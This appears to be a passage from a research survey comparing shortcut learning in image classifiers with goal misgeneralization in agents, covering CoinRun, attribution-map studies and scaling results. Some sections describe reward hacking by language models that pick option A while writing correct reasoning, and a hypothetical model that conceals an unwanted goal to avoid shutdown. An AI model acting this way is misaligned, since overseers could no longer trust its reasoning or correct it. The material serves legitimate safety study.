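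With CFKD, the teacher has to recognise a smile but doesn't have to identify the tag as the problem. The method can also reveal things that attribution maps handle badly, such as a change of colour or the absence of a feature. Bender and colleagues tested it on five data sets. They measured accuracy separately for each combination of class and cue and then averaged the results, so that high accuracy on common combinations would not mask failures on rare ones. On artificial pictures in which the intended concept was the brightness of a small square and the cue was the brightness of the background, the average rose from 51.1% to 94.5%. CFKD did best on four of the five data sets, even though the researchers had given the competing repairs perfect labels for the cue. On the fifth, a set of tissue samples from two hospitals, it came second with 78.7%, behind RR-ClArC with 81.3%. It also worked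 when the cue predicted the label perfectly, which left no counterexamples in the training data.

In a control experiment that replaced the teacher with a random process, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance, so the extra pictures helped only because the teacher's judgments of them were correct. In most of the experiments the teacher was a second network, trained on data without the spurious correlation. A person with a real problem would not have such data. The choice of generative method also mattered, since accuracy on the squares stayed at 51.1% with one alternative.

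Delzer and Bender, who had both worked on CFKD, later compared it with four other repairs under harder conditions. Each of their main data sets had only 1,000 pictures for training and validation combined. In the symmetric versions, the cue agreed with the label in 98% of pictures, and each of the two combinations that broke this pattern had only eight training pictures and two validation pictures. In the asymmetric versions, only one combination was rare. They also used 1,507 real pictures of ovarian follicles, in which the number of cell layers determines the stage of growth but a network could easily rely on size instead. Before repair, the network for the symmetric squares data set scored 97.5% on validation pictures and 51.1% on balanced test pictures.

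They ran each repair that needs cue labels in two versions, one with the true labels and one with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis. The table gives average accuracy over the combinations for seven of their nine tests.

| Test | Before repair | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, labels from clustering | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 79.6 | 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 92.4 | 90.4 | 91.5 |
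| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7 | 74.5 | no usable labels | 79.1 |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 | 78.6 | no usable labels | 87.2 |
| Tissue samples, symmetric | 55.3 | 81.3 | no usable labels | 78.7 |
| Tissue samples, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 79.8 | 68.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD had the best average in six of the nine tests when the other methods had true labels. On the asymmetric tissue samples, it did not improve the average, and accuracy on the worst combination fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. On the follicles, RR-ClArC with labels from clustering made the network worse. Delzer and Bender warn that with two validation pictures per rare combination, nobody can choose settings reliably, which may be why imperfect labels sometimes beat true ones.

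The missing entries matter more for the hopeful view, because in four of the nine tests clustering did not yield usable labels, even though Delzer and Bender knew what the cue was. The failures included both tests with blond hair, where the cue was the person's gender, which depends on many features of a face at once. Some of the acceptable clusters took extensive adjustment, and Delzer and Bender question whether someone who didn't know the cue could have found them. Defenders of the method can reply that labelling nearly every picture correctly is harder than noticing one suspicious cluster, and that few real data sets are this small and this skewed. But clustering worked best on simple cues, such as the brightness of the background, as one would expect if the method misses the same cues as the people using it.

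Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, address the vocabulary of explanations directly. Their method, DictXAI, writes each input as a weighted sum of patterns from a dictionary, plus a residual for whatever the dictionary cannot express:

x = α₁d₁ + … + α_K d_K + d₀.

It then divides the model's output among the patterns and the residual, usually by relevance propagation, so that

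R₀ + R₁ + … + R_K = f(x).

The dictionary may contain mathematical waveforms, laboratory measurements of known substances, or strokes learned from the data. For heart recordings, Schnake and colleagues used 300,000 waveforms based on the shapes that cardiologists look for. The explanations showed that a network that distinguishes narrow heartbeat signals from wide ones relied mainly on detecting the wide ones. An ordinary map had only highlighted where the heartbeats were.

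To test repair, they added a watermark to every handwritten 6 in a training set and trained a small network on it. They then removed from the pictures the dictionary patterns that overlapped most with the watermark in the network's explanations. They trained a new network on the cleaned pictures and tested it on digits with watermarks spread evenly over all classes. Across three kinds of watermark, the new network came within 0.7 percentage points of one trained on pictures that never had a watermark. The best results required removing 1.0% to 5.8% of the patterns. Unlike correcting a model, cleaning the data also prevents the next model trained on it from learning the shortcut.

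The experiment did not test whether the method could find an unknown cue, because the researchers supplied a mask showing exactly where the watermark was. A dictionary might still help with a cue that nobody has located. If the residual received a large share of the relevance, the model would probably be using something the dictionary had no pattern for, and someone would then have to work out what it was.

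## The view that shortcut classifiers say little about agents with goals

The warning and the hopeful view both depend on photo classifiers being a fair guide to the systems people worry about. Sceptics doubt this for two reasons. First, the known shortcuts came from weak models and small or faulty datasets, so larger models and more varied data should remove them. Second, a classifier does not pursue goals, so its reliance on a wrong feature is poor evidence about whether an agent would have a wrong goal.

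The researchers who supplied these points may not have meant them as reasons to ignore the classifier cases. Shah and colleagues' paper on goal misgeneralization says that larger models, more training data and more computing power can often make systems more robust, and cites CLIP as one example. *Corner Cases* (2025) reports earlier findings that more accurate models rely less on backgrounds and that reliance on spurious cues depends more on a model's training data than on how it is trained.

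Langosco and colleagues distinguish an agent that stops functioning in a new situation from one that competently pursues the wrong goal. The first can only cause accidents, while the second can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. They consider the two failures hard to tell apart in models that learn from labelled examples. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) go further in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* and classify shortcut learning as a capability failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes shortcut learning and goal misgeneralization as closely similar, but says that shortcut learning concerns shortcut policies, which are wrong rules for what to do, while goal misgeneralization concerns shortcut reward functions, which are wrong standards of success. On this view, the horse classifier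 lacks the competence that would make a wrong goal dangerous.

### Do larger models rely less on spurious cues?

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 CLIP-style models with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns. Each model did three tasks without further training. The first was ordinary ImageNet classification. The second was to tell blond hair from other hair in photographs of celebrities, where gender is a spurious cue because few of the blond people are men. The third was to tell city cars from country cars in composite pictures with two spurious cues, the background and an added object such as a traffic light or a cow.

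For hair and cars, the researchers sorted the pictures into groups, one for each combination of label and cues, and scored each model on the group where it did worst:

worst-group accuracy = min_g accuracy(g).

| | ImageNet accuracy | Hair, worst group | Cars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Rank correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
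| Average change when only model size increased | +2.63 points | −0.56 points | −4.22 points |

The bottom row comes from 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them, but it did better on the cars in 12 and worse in 13. The differences on the cars varied widely, so the negative average is weak evidence that size does harm. Still, neither being larger nor scoring well on ImageNet reliably protected a model. Two models that both scored about 83% on ImageNet scored 86.4% and 31.2% on their worst group of cars.

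Training data had a clearer effect. Models trained on about 2 billion carefully filtered pictures averaged 78.7% on their worst group of cars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on 2.5 billion unfiltered pictures. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, which may be too strong, because the makers of the filtered collection had also enriched it in other ways and the two averages cover different models. Still, comparisons that changed only the training data showed a difference in the same direction.

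Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested larger systems that answer questions about pictures. They started with 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out errors that seemed to come from a spurious cue, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. For each cue, the researchers generated ten pictures with it and ten without it. They kept the cue if it lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more, which left 124 cues.

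Random guessing would have scored 40.7% on the generated pictures with the cue. A Llama model with 11 billion parameters scored 42.6% and one with 90 billion scored 38.1%, although the larger one did better on ordinary questions. Two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, scored 42.8% and 42.4%. GPT-4o scored 47.0%, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 23.4%. The low scores are weak evidence of how often such errors occur, because the researchers chose questions that models of the time had failed. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

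The same experiments provide some of the best evidence for training on varied data. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on generated pictures showing many different cues, and its accuracy on cues absent from fine-tuning rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points. They take this drop as a sign that models depend on shortcuts for some of their normal performance. Another possibility is that the model learned a new shortcut of avoiding the obvious answer, since that answer was wrong throughout the fine-tuning data.

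Other comparisons also found mixed effects of model size. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), the larger of two openly available vision-language models was ahead in 74.8% of comparisons, but larger models may have been more susceptible to plausible wrong options on tests that require a lot of knowledge. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which language models used extra capacity to follow misleading signals. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studied reward models, which score another model's answers during training and so can reward that model for satisfying their shortcuts. The largest of three reward models, with 8 billion parameters, was the most accurate overall, but all three did poorly on some data unlike their training data. A training method designed to counter shortcuts raised the three models' accuracy on unfamiliar data by 6.4, 6.8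 and 10.4 points, with the largest gain for the largest model.

So the sceptics have a better case for varied, well-chosen data than for size. But the data has to include cases where the cue doesn't match the concept, and Shah and colleagues warn that developers often fail to anticipate those even in image classification. There is also less evidence about the systems that matter most. Developers of the leading commercial models often keep the models' size secret, which makes claims about scale hard to check, and *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) says that shortcut learning has only recently begun to get attention in robotics.

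### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the right end. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure how well agents handle levels they have never seen. A computer generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them.

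Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched what the designers wanted. In every training level, the coin lay next to the wall at the right end. The agents became good at reaching the coin.

For the test, the researchers put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged obstacles and got to the end of the level, but it usually ran past the coin. It had learned something like "go right", which earned the same reward as "get the coin" throughout training.

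The share of coins collected can hide this failure, because an agent heading right often bumps into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, an agent of the same kind got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%. The difference may exist only because the first agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. When Shah and colleagues repeated the original experiment, their agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible.

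Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in a growing share of the training levels. With random coins in just 2% of levels, agents went for the coin much more reliably, and larger shares helped further. The result is surprising because the proxy cost so little. An agent that ignores the coin would still collect it by accident in about 55% of the altered levels, if the follow-up's figure applies here. If it otherwise always succeeded, it would lose only

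0.02 × (1 − 0.55) = 0.009,

or about 0.9% of the available reward. By contrast, in one of the simplicity-bias experiments, networks kept using a cue that was wrong 5% of the time.

This does not establish how widely an object's position must vary in general. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coin over the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. In a maze game where a mouse had always found its cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on the cheese's location.

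Trainers also need some way to get the helpful levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes choosing training levels by regret, which is the gap between the best possible result on level θ and the result of the agent's policy π:

regret(π, θ) = V_best(θ) − V(π, θ).

The goal of training is then to minimize the largest regret. In CoinRun, an agent that runs to the end has no regret on ordinary levels and high regret on many levels with the coin elsewhere, so training should concentrate on the levels that expose the proxy. The designers don't need to suspect the proxy in advance, but they do need to choose a level generator that can move the coin.

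### What does it mean to say that the agent had a goal?

The CoinRun agent's network had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that predicted future reward, and they learned different substitutes for the intended goal. The critic predicted more reward near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, it did so in all 114 cases, even though the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value the wall, so saying that the agent wanted to reach the end of the level oversimplifies what happened inside it.

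The researchers also made attribution maps for the critic. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, but could not show whether the coin mattered too. Moving the coin and opening the wall gave clearer evidence than the maps, as interventions also did with the horse photographs.

To say when behaviour counts as pursuing a goal, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path τ:

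p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R),

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d).

The score for the agent explanation is a weighted sum of the chances of seeing that path from a system pursuing each possible reward R. The score for the device explanation is the same kind of sum over fixed rules d for how to act in each situation. The weights η represent how plausible each reward or rule was beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the system earns little reward in the new environment and the agent explanation is, on average, more likely than the device explanation.

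They tried this on generated paths in a small grid world. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the paths that led directly to the goal's old position, and 0.067 for paths that mostly wandered at random. The researchers admit that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that they never formally define what counts as low reward.

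Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that covers several classifiers, including one that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. Its "goal", on their definition, was to detect snow. The horse classifier may qualify too. Whether a classifier can have a goal therefore depends partly on the definition, and the sceptics need to identify a difference between classifiers and agents that matters under any definition.

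In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) offer evidence about how features and goals are related. They trained 298 agents to find coloured shapes, such as a red cross, in mazes. Some agents learned one target and others two in succession. They then tested each agent on every pair from 24 objects, recording which object it reached first in each of 100 mazes per pair.

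Nothing in training had told the agents how to choose between these objects. To see whether the choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and modelled the chance of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining pairs about 90% of the time. The agents had fairly orderly preferences, which depended on the most noticeable features of their training targets. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training lasted into the second and could keep new ones from forming.

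This weakens the claim that a wrong feature has nothing to do with a wrong goal. The goal these agents learned depended heavily on which features the network picked up most readily, which is also a common explanation of classifier shortcuts. But it is hard to predict which features those will be. In an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, so in that case it followed colour rather than shape.

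### Failures outside CoinRun

Agents can learn wrong goals without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten examples of how to evaluate simple expressions such as x + y − 3. Every example had two unknowns, and the model was supposed to ask the user for their values before calculating. Gopher did well on expressions with one or three unknowns. When given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked what 6 was and then answered 8. It could still do the arithmetic, but its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question first, which was also consistent with all ten examples.

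Another of their cases shows how competence can make a failure worse. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training a partner that knew the order often led the way. When the researchers swapped in a partner that used a wrong order, the agent kept following it and collecting penalties. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its own penalties. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which lowered its score much less. The researchers found this problem in an existing system and had not designed the agent to fail.

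An agent can also cause the distribution shift that exposes its proxy, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph does not change the next. In a small simulated forest, Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was still clumsy, chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down the whole forest and then got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing.

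The Pinball network that nudged the table and ignored its flippers was doing what its score rewarded. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralization, in which an agent does poorly by the reward it was trained on. If unintended behaviour earns a high reward, they consider the reward itself to be at fault. Lapuschkin and colleagues call the nudging a game loophole and say that exploiting it is rational if only the score counts.

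*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* gives a formal test for such faults. Let r* be the reward people really care about, r̂ the one they use in its place, and J the total reward a policy can expect. Then r̂ is hackable if there are two policies π₁ and π₂ for which

J_r̂(π₁) > J_r̂(π₂) and J_r*(π₁) < J_r*(π₂).

If the designers wanted skilful play with the flippers, nudging is π₁ and skilful play is π₂. Random coin positions helped in CoinRun because agents that ignored the coin earned less reward. But more varied Pinball tables would not help if nudging still scored best on all of them. The designers would have to change the score or the rules about tilting.

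### Language models that learn the wrong goal from correct rewards

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran an experiment on language models that was much like CoinRun. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained ten models on them by reinforcement learning. In one version of the training, the right answer was always option A. Only correct answers were rewarded, but a model could get them either by solving the problem or by choosing A.

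On 135 new questions with the answers shuffled, many of the models kept choosing A. The accuracy of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 82% to 31%, and it chose A 94% of the time. Unlike the smaller Qwen models, the larger ones mostly avoided this, but across model families size did not reliably predict which models would.

Some models could still do the mathematics. They wrote out reasoning that reached the right number and then chose A anyway. Another language model, acting as judge, found this in 66% of answers from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, compared with 6% after training on shuffled answers. A stricter check that looked for the right final number found it in only 19%, so the exact rate is uncertain. A user who read only the reasoning could think the model was following the intended concept.

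The habit of choosing A could spread to unrelated questions. In a test on one moral question, the most susceptible model chose the harmful option 84% of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B. The model was following the letter rather than a preference for harm, but it still gave harmful answers. After 200 further training steps with shuffled answers, some models recovered on mathematics, but two of the three copies of the most susceptible model still chose A on about 84% of general-knowledge questions. Recovery on the original task was therefore not enough to show that the proxy had gone.

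A sceptic can reasonably question whether "choose A" is a goal. A fixed rule explains that behaviour at least as well as a reward does, so the behaviour may fail the agent test of Langosco and colleagues while passing the looser one. Mishra and colleagues show that a model can keep the relevant ability and stop using it to choose its answers, but they do not show a language model planning to obtain more As.

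Barzdukas and colleagues distinguished more clearly between what a model can do and what it does. They trained a small language model to answer about half the time as "Alice" and half the time as "Bob". Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. They then rewarded the model for correct answers on A questions only. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions were the same apart from the label. The further training had shifted the model towards Alice's behaviour, one of the two it already had.

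They also analyse an idealised mixture of fixed policies, in which policy i has weight w_i and expected reward r_i. Training adjusts a number η_i behind each weight, with w_i proportional to e^(η_i), in the direction that increases the average reward J. This gives

dη_i/dt = w_i(r_i − J).

For two policies i and j that both earn the highest reward r_max,

d/dt ln(w_i / w_j) = (w_i − w_j)(r_max − J).

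The right-hand side is positive whenever policy i starts with the larger weight and the average reward is still below the maximum. Training therefore increases that policy's lead, even though the reward does not favour it. Suppose a model starts with 50% of its weight on a policy that runs to the end of the level, 25% on one that seeks the coin and 25% on a useless one. The first two always earn the full reward and the third earns nothing. When the useless policy's weight has fallen to 1%, the policy that runs to the end has about 85% and the one that seeks the coin has about 14%.

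Real networks are not mixtures of fixed policies, and Barzdukas and colleagues say their construction may not resemble natural failures. Still, it shows that training can favor one goal over another even when both earn the same reward. An early preference for an easy feature could grow while every measured score improves.

### Comparing a wrong feature with a wrong goal

The horse classifier and the CoinRun agent went wrong in similar ways during training. They differed mostly in what happened afterwards.

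| | Horse classifier | CoinRun agent |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy that fitted the training data | Copyright tag | Right end of the level |
| Scores before the shift | High | High |
| What exposed the proxy | A horse without the tag, or the tag without a horse | A coin away from the end |
| Behaviour after the shift | Wrong labels | Skilled movement toward the wrong place |
| Effect on later inputs | None by itself | Each move changes what comes next |
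| Concealment | No sign of it, and no way to plan it | No sign of it, but possible in principle for more capable agents |

The upper half of the table supports an inference from classifiers to agents. Good performance in training does not show what an agent is pursuing, for the same reason that it did not show the classifier's reliance on the tag. In the original CoinRun training, the two goals almost never led to different rewards, so no amount of practice on those levels could separate them.

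The amount of harm can differ because a classifier judges each picture separately, while an agent acts on the results of its earlier actions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agents built on language models, says that even a small gap between the intended and the learned objective can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. If the two objectives conflict at 1% of steps, independently of one another, a 100-step task has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of at least one conflict. Some training methods check intermediate steps as well as final answers, but according to the survey, the evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics and does not show that they catch an agent pursuing a wrong objective throughout a long task.

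The classifier cases also cannot be used to estimate how often advanced agents will have wrong goals. Most of the agent experiments cannot either, because their designers often set up the proxy on purpose. Shah and colleagues say this of many of their own examples, and call for research on how often goal misgeneralization happens and how it changes with scale. The sceptics are right that the frequent use of shortcuts by classifiers does not directly imply that advanced agents will often have bad goals.

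People who hold this view have a weaker case if they take comfort from the differences between classifiers and agents, because those differences mostly make an agent's failure more serious. Concealment is the clearest example. Shah and colleagues imagine a model that has an unwanted goal and knows that people may shut it down if it misbehaves. During training, it would act exactly like a model with the intended goal. The horse classifier did nothing to hide the tag, so the success of attribution maps there is little evidence that they would work on a model like this. But such a model would have to represent somewhere that its actions are unwanted, which the horse classifier did not. Shah and colleagues think interpretability methods might detect this representation, though they add that a model could learn to deceive those methods too. Audits of language models with deliberately planted objectives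 test this more directly than any photo classifier can.

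## Did detection depend on cues that people could see and suspect?

The copyright tag was easier for researchers to find because it was visible in the picture and confined to one place, which a map could highlight. Nobody had suspected it, but anyone who looked at that corner could tell that copyright text has nothing to do with horses. Other cues are harder to find. People can easily overlook a slightly blurred background, even though it has a location. A change in the brightness of a whole picture may be obvious, but a map cannot isolate it to one region.

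The hopeful view holds only if explanation methods work when nobody suspects the cue. In two sets of controlled experiments, researchers planted cues so that they knew which models relied on them and could check the explanations. The results mostly counted against this view.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The engineer doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital's tag in the images. The researchers ask whether an explanation method would reveal this.

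To find out, the researchers trained networks to judge bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and tell ten dog breeds apart. They made some networks rely on a cue by adding it to the training pictures of only one class. The cue was a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the bone-age task, for instance, they added the tag to the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

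Training on such pictures does not guarantee that a network uses the cue, so the researchers measured its reliance with a spurious score. They took pictures without the cue that the model did not assign to the cue's class j, and then added the cue:

spurious score = P(answer with cue = j | answer without cue ≠ j).

Suppose a model puts 200 untagged X-rays into age groups other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag changes 180 of those answers to "pre-puberty". Its score is 180/200, or 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as reliant on a cue if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class. The test was much like pasting the copyright tag into the picture of the sports car, repeated over many pictures. It showed what each model used before anyone looked at an explanation.

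### Maps for known and unknown cues

The researchers tested four attribution methods. The input gradient measures how much a model's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradients for 50 noisy copies of a picture, and integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the actual picture. Guided backpropagation keeps only positive signals as it works back through the network.

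They compared maps using structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. They used it in three main ways:

- For a known cue, they compared a reliant model's map of a picture containing the cue with an ideal map that highlighted only the cue. A high value is good.
- For an unknown cue, they compared the maps of reliant and normal models on pictures without the cue. A high value is bad, because nothing in the reliant model's map would alert the engineer.
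- For false alarms, they compared a normal model's map of a picture containing the cue with the same ideal map. A high value is bad here too, because the map would accuse a model that ignores the cue.

The table gives the averages for the bone-age task.

| Method | Tag, known | Tag, unknown | Tag, false alarm | Blur, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
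| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The maps did highlight a tag that the model relied on. But they also highlighted a tag that the model ignored, and not much more faintly. On dog breeds, the input-gradient maps of normal models matched the ideal map slightly better than those of reliant models did, at 0.76 compared with 0.71. All four methods did badly on the blur, even with pictures that contained it. (The blur figures need some caution, because another table in the appendix gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what looks like the same comparison.)

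Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods cannot reveal an unknown cue. Their figures for unknown cues are harder to interpret than this suggests, because three of the four show only weak similarity between reliant and normal models, which means the maps did differ. But the engineer has no normal model to compare with, and a difference between two maps does not show which model has the problem. The measure, structural similarity, may also be unreliable. When Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) applied it to simple artificial pictures in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for a known cue, compared with 1.000 for perfect maps.

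The other two kinds of explanation depended even more on what the user already knew. TCAV, a concept-based method, measures how strongly a model's answer responds to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. It revealed reliance on the tag and the stripe when the researchers supplied examples of them, but it did not reveal reliance on the blur. When they supplied only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, a statistical test could not distinguish models that relied on a shortcut from normal ones. TCAV did give fewer false alarms than the maps.

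The third kind ranks the training pictures by their influence on an answer. If a test picture had the cue, the training pictures that most influenced a model that relied on the cue tended to have it too. A common check on such rankings is whether the top pictures belong to the same class as the test picture. Reliant models did better on this check than normal ones, so someone who did not know about the cue might draw the wrong conclusion.

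### What 200 people made of the explanations

A similarity score may not predict what people notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious cues. A control group saw only the model's predictions. The table shows the median ratings.

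| What participants saw | Reliant model, no warning | Reliant model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, participants who saw explanations gave the reliant model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 in the control group. The difference was statistically significant for all three kinds of explanation, but 3 is only the middle of the scale. Participants rejected the reliant model only when they had both a warning and the concept scores.

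The researchers take this as evidence that none of the methods works for unknown cues. That seems right if the user has to reject the model outright. But a doubtful engineer could run more tests, and people who saw SmoothGrad maps or concept scores did rate the reliant model lower than the normal one. People who saw influential training pictures gave both models a 3, so the pictures seem only to have made them cautious. Any single one-point difference is weak evidence, though, because in the control group the people with a warning rated the reliant model above the normal one.

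The blur, which the researchers call "non-visible", still covered a definite part of the picture. They chose three localised cues because the cues' known locations gave them an ideal map for comparison. Their results therefore cover a cue that is hard to notice, but not one without a location.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

The false alarms suggest that attribution maps may highlight whatever stands out in a picture, whether or not the model relies on it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this directly in *Feature salience* (preprint, February 2026). They had the horse photographs in mind, and one of their methods was layer-wise relevance propagation with the same settings as in the earlier work.

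The researchers took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image. In the balanced version, half of the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it gave no information about the animal. The third version had no watermarks. They trained the same type of network on each version, using five random splits of the pictures and five random starting points for each split.

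They measured accuracy by AUROC, which is the chance that a model gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. Guessing scores 0.5. To measure what the maps highlighted, they calculated

relative importance = (mean importance of the watermark's pixels) / (mean importance of all pixels).

A value of 2 means that the watermark's pixels got twice the average importance. The table's importance figures are for one version of relevance propagation, averaged over cats and dogs.

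| Watermarks in training | AUROC, confounded pictures | AUROC, balanced pictures | Importance with watermark | Importance without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The accuracy figures show that the first model had learned the shortcut. Its AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal, while the balanced model stayed at 0.89. The maps barely reflected this. They highlighted the watermark in all three cases, and most strongly for the models trained without watermarks. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no model, gave the watermark area 1.7 times the average importance, the same as the balanced model's maps.

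Across the five attribution methods, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance. In the comparison between the confounded and balanced models, whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained only 2% or 3%. The difference between the models was small but consistent and in the expected direction, so the maps contained some information about reliance on the watermark. But a person looking at one model's map would be unlikely to notice it.

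The researchers then changed how the computer stored the pictures, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The pictures and the models' accuracy were unchanged, but two methods now gave the watermark area less importance when the watermark was present, and a third did so for two of the three kinds of model. The formula for relevance propagation suggests that this happened because a pixel stored as 0 gets no relevance, however much the model depends on that spot being white. The other two methods still highlighted the watermark, probably because of its sharp edges. Two versions of relevance propagation gave opposite results for the same pictures.

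A second study used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. In the confounded version, the researchers darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. AUROC for the resulting models fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced pictures, so this shortcut hurt performance more than the watermark did. The researchers split each picture into hue, lightness and saturation, then measured how much importance the maps gave to lightness. For four of the five methods, that importance depended mainly on how bright the test picture was, and models that relied on lightness got much the same maps as models that did not. The fifth, an older method called deconvolution, gave more importance to lightness in both darkened and brightened pictures, but only for models trained on the confounded version.

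### How much can these experiments show?

Clark and colleagues used only one standard type of network and left the explanation methods on their default settings. They did not control the information in the rest of the picture, so they cannot rule out that the animals got as much importance as the watermark, or more. They also accept that what a model learned may somewhat influence the maps. They mention work on tuning the methods to improve the maps, but object that tuning requires someone to mark the right answer in advance, which nobody can do for an unknown cue.

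Someone defending the maps could raise two further objections. The first is that a map that highlights the watermark might be a true account of the model's computation. A model trained on the balanced pictures may have to use the watermark to subtract it from the animal underneath. The watermark would then be what statisticians call a suppressor, a feature that has no information about the class but helps the model use features that do. The researchers acknowledge this but reply that a person who sees the map cannot tell a harmless suppressor from a shortcut. That is a good reply for anyone who wants to find shortcuts, but it is less convincing as an argument that the maps have nothing to do with the model.

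The second objection is that the researchers ignored the sign of each score, so they could not distinguish a watermark that consistently counted as evidence for "dog" from one whose pixels counted partly for and partly against. A model that relies on the watermark might differ from a normal one in this way. Their shortcut was also imperfect, since a model that used only the watermark would be right 80% of the time. With a stronger shortcut, the maps of the confounded and balanced models might have differed more.

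### The horse photographs again

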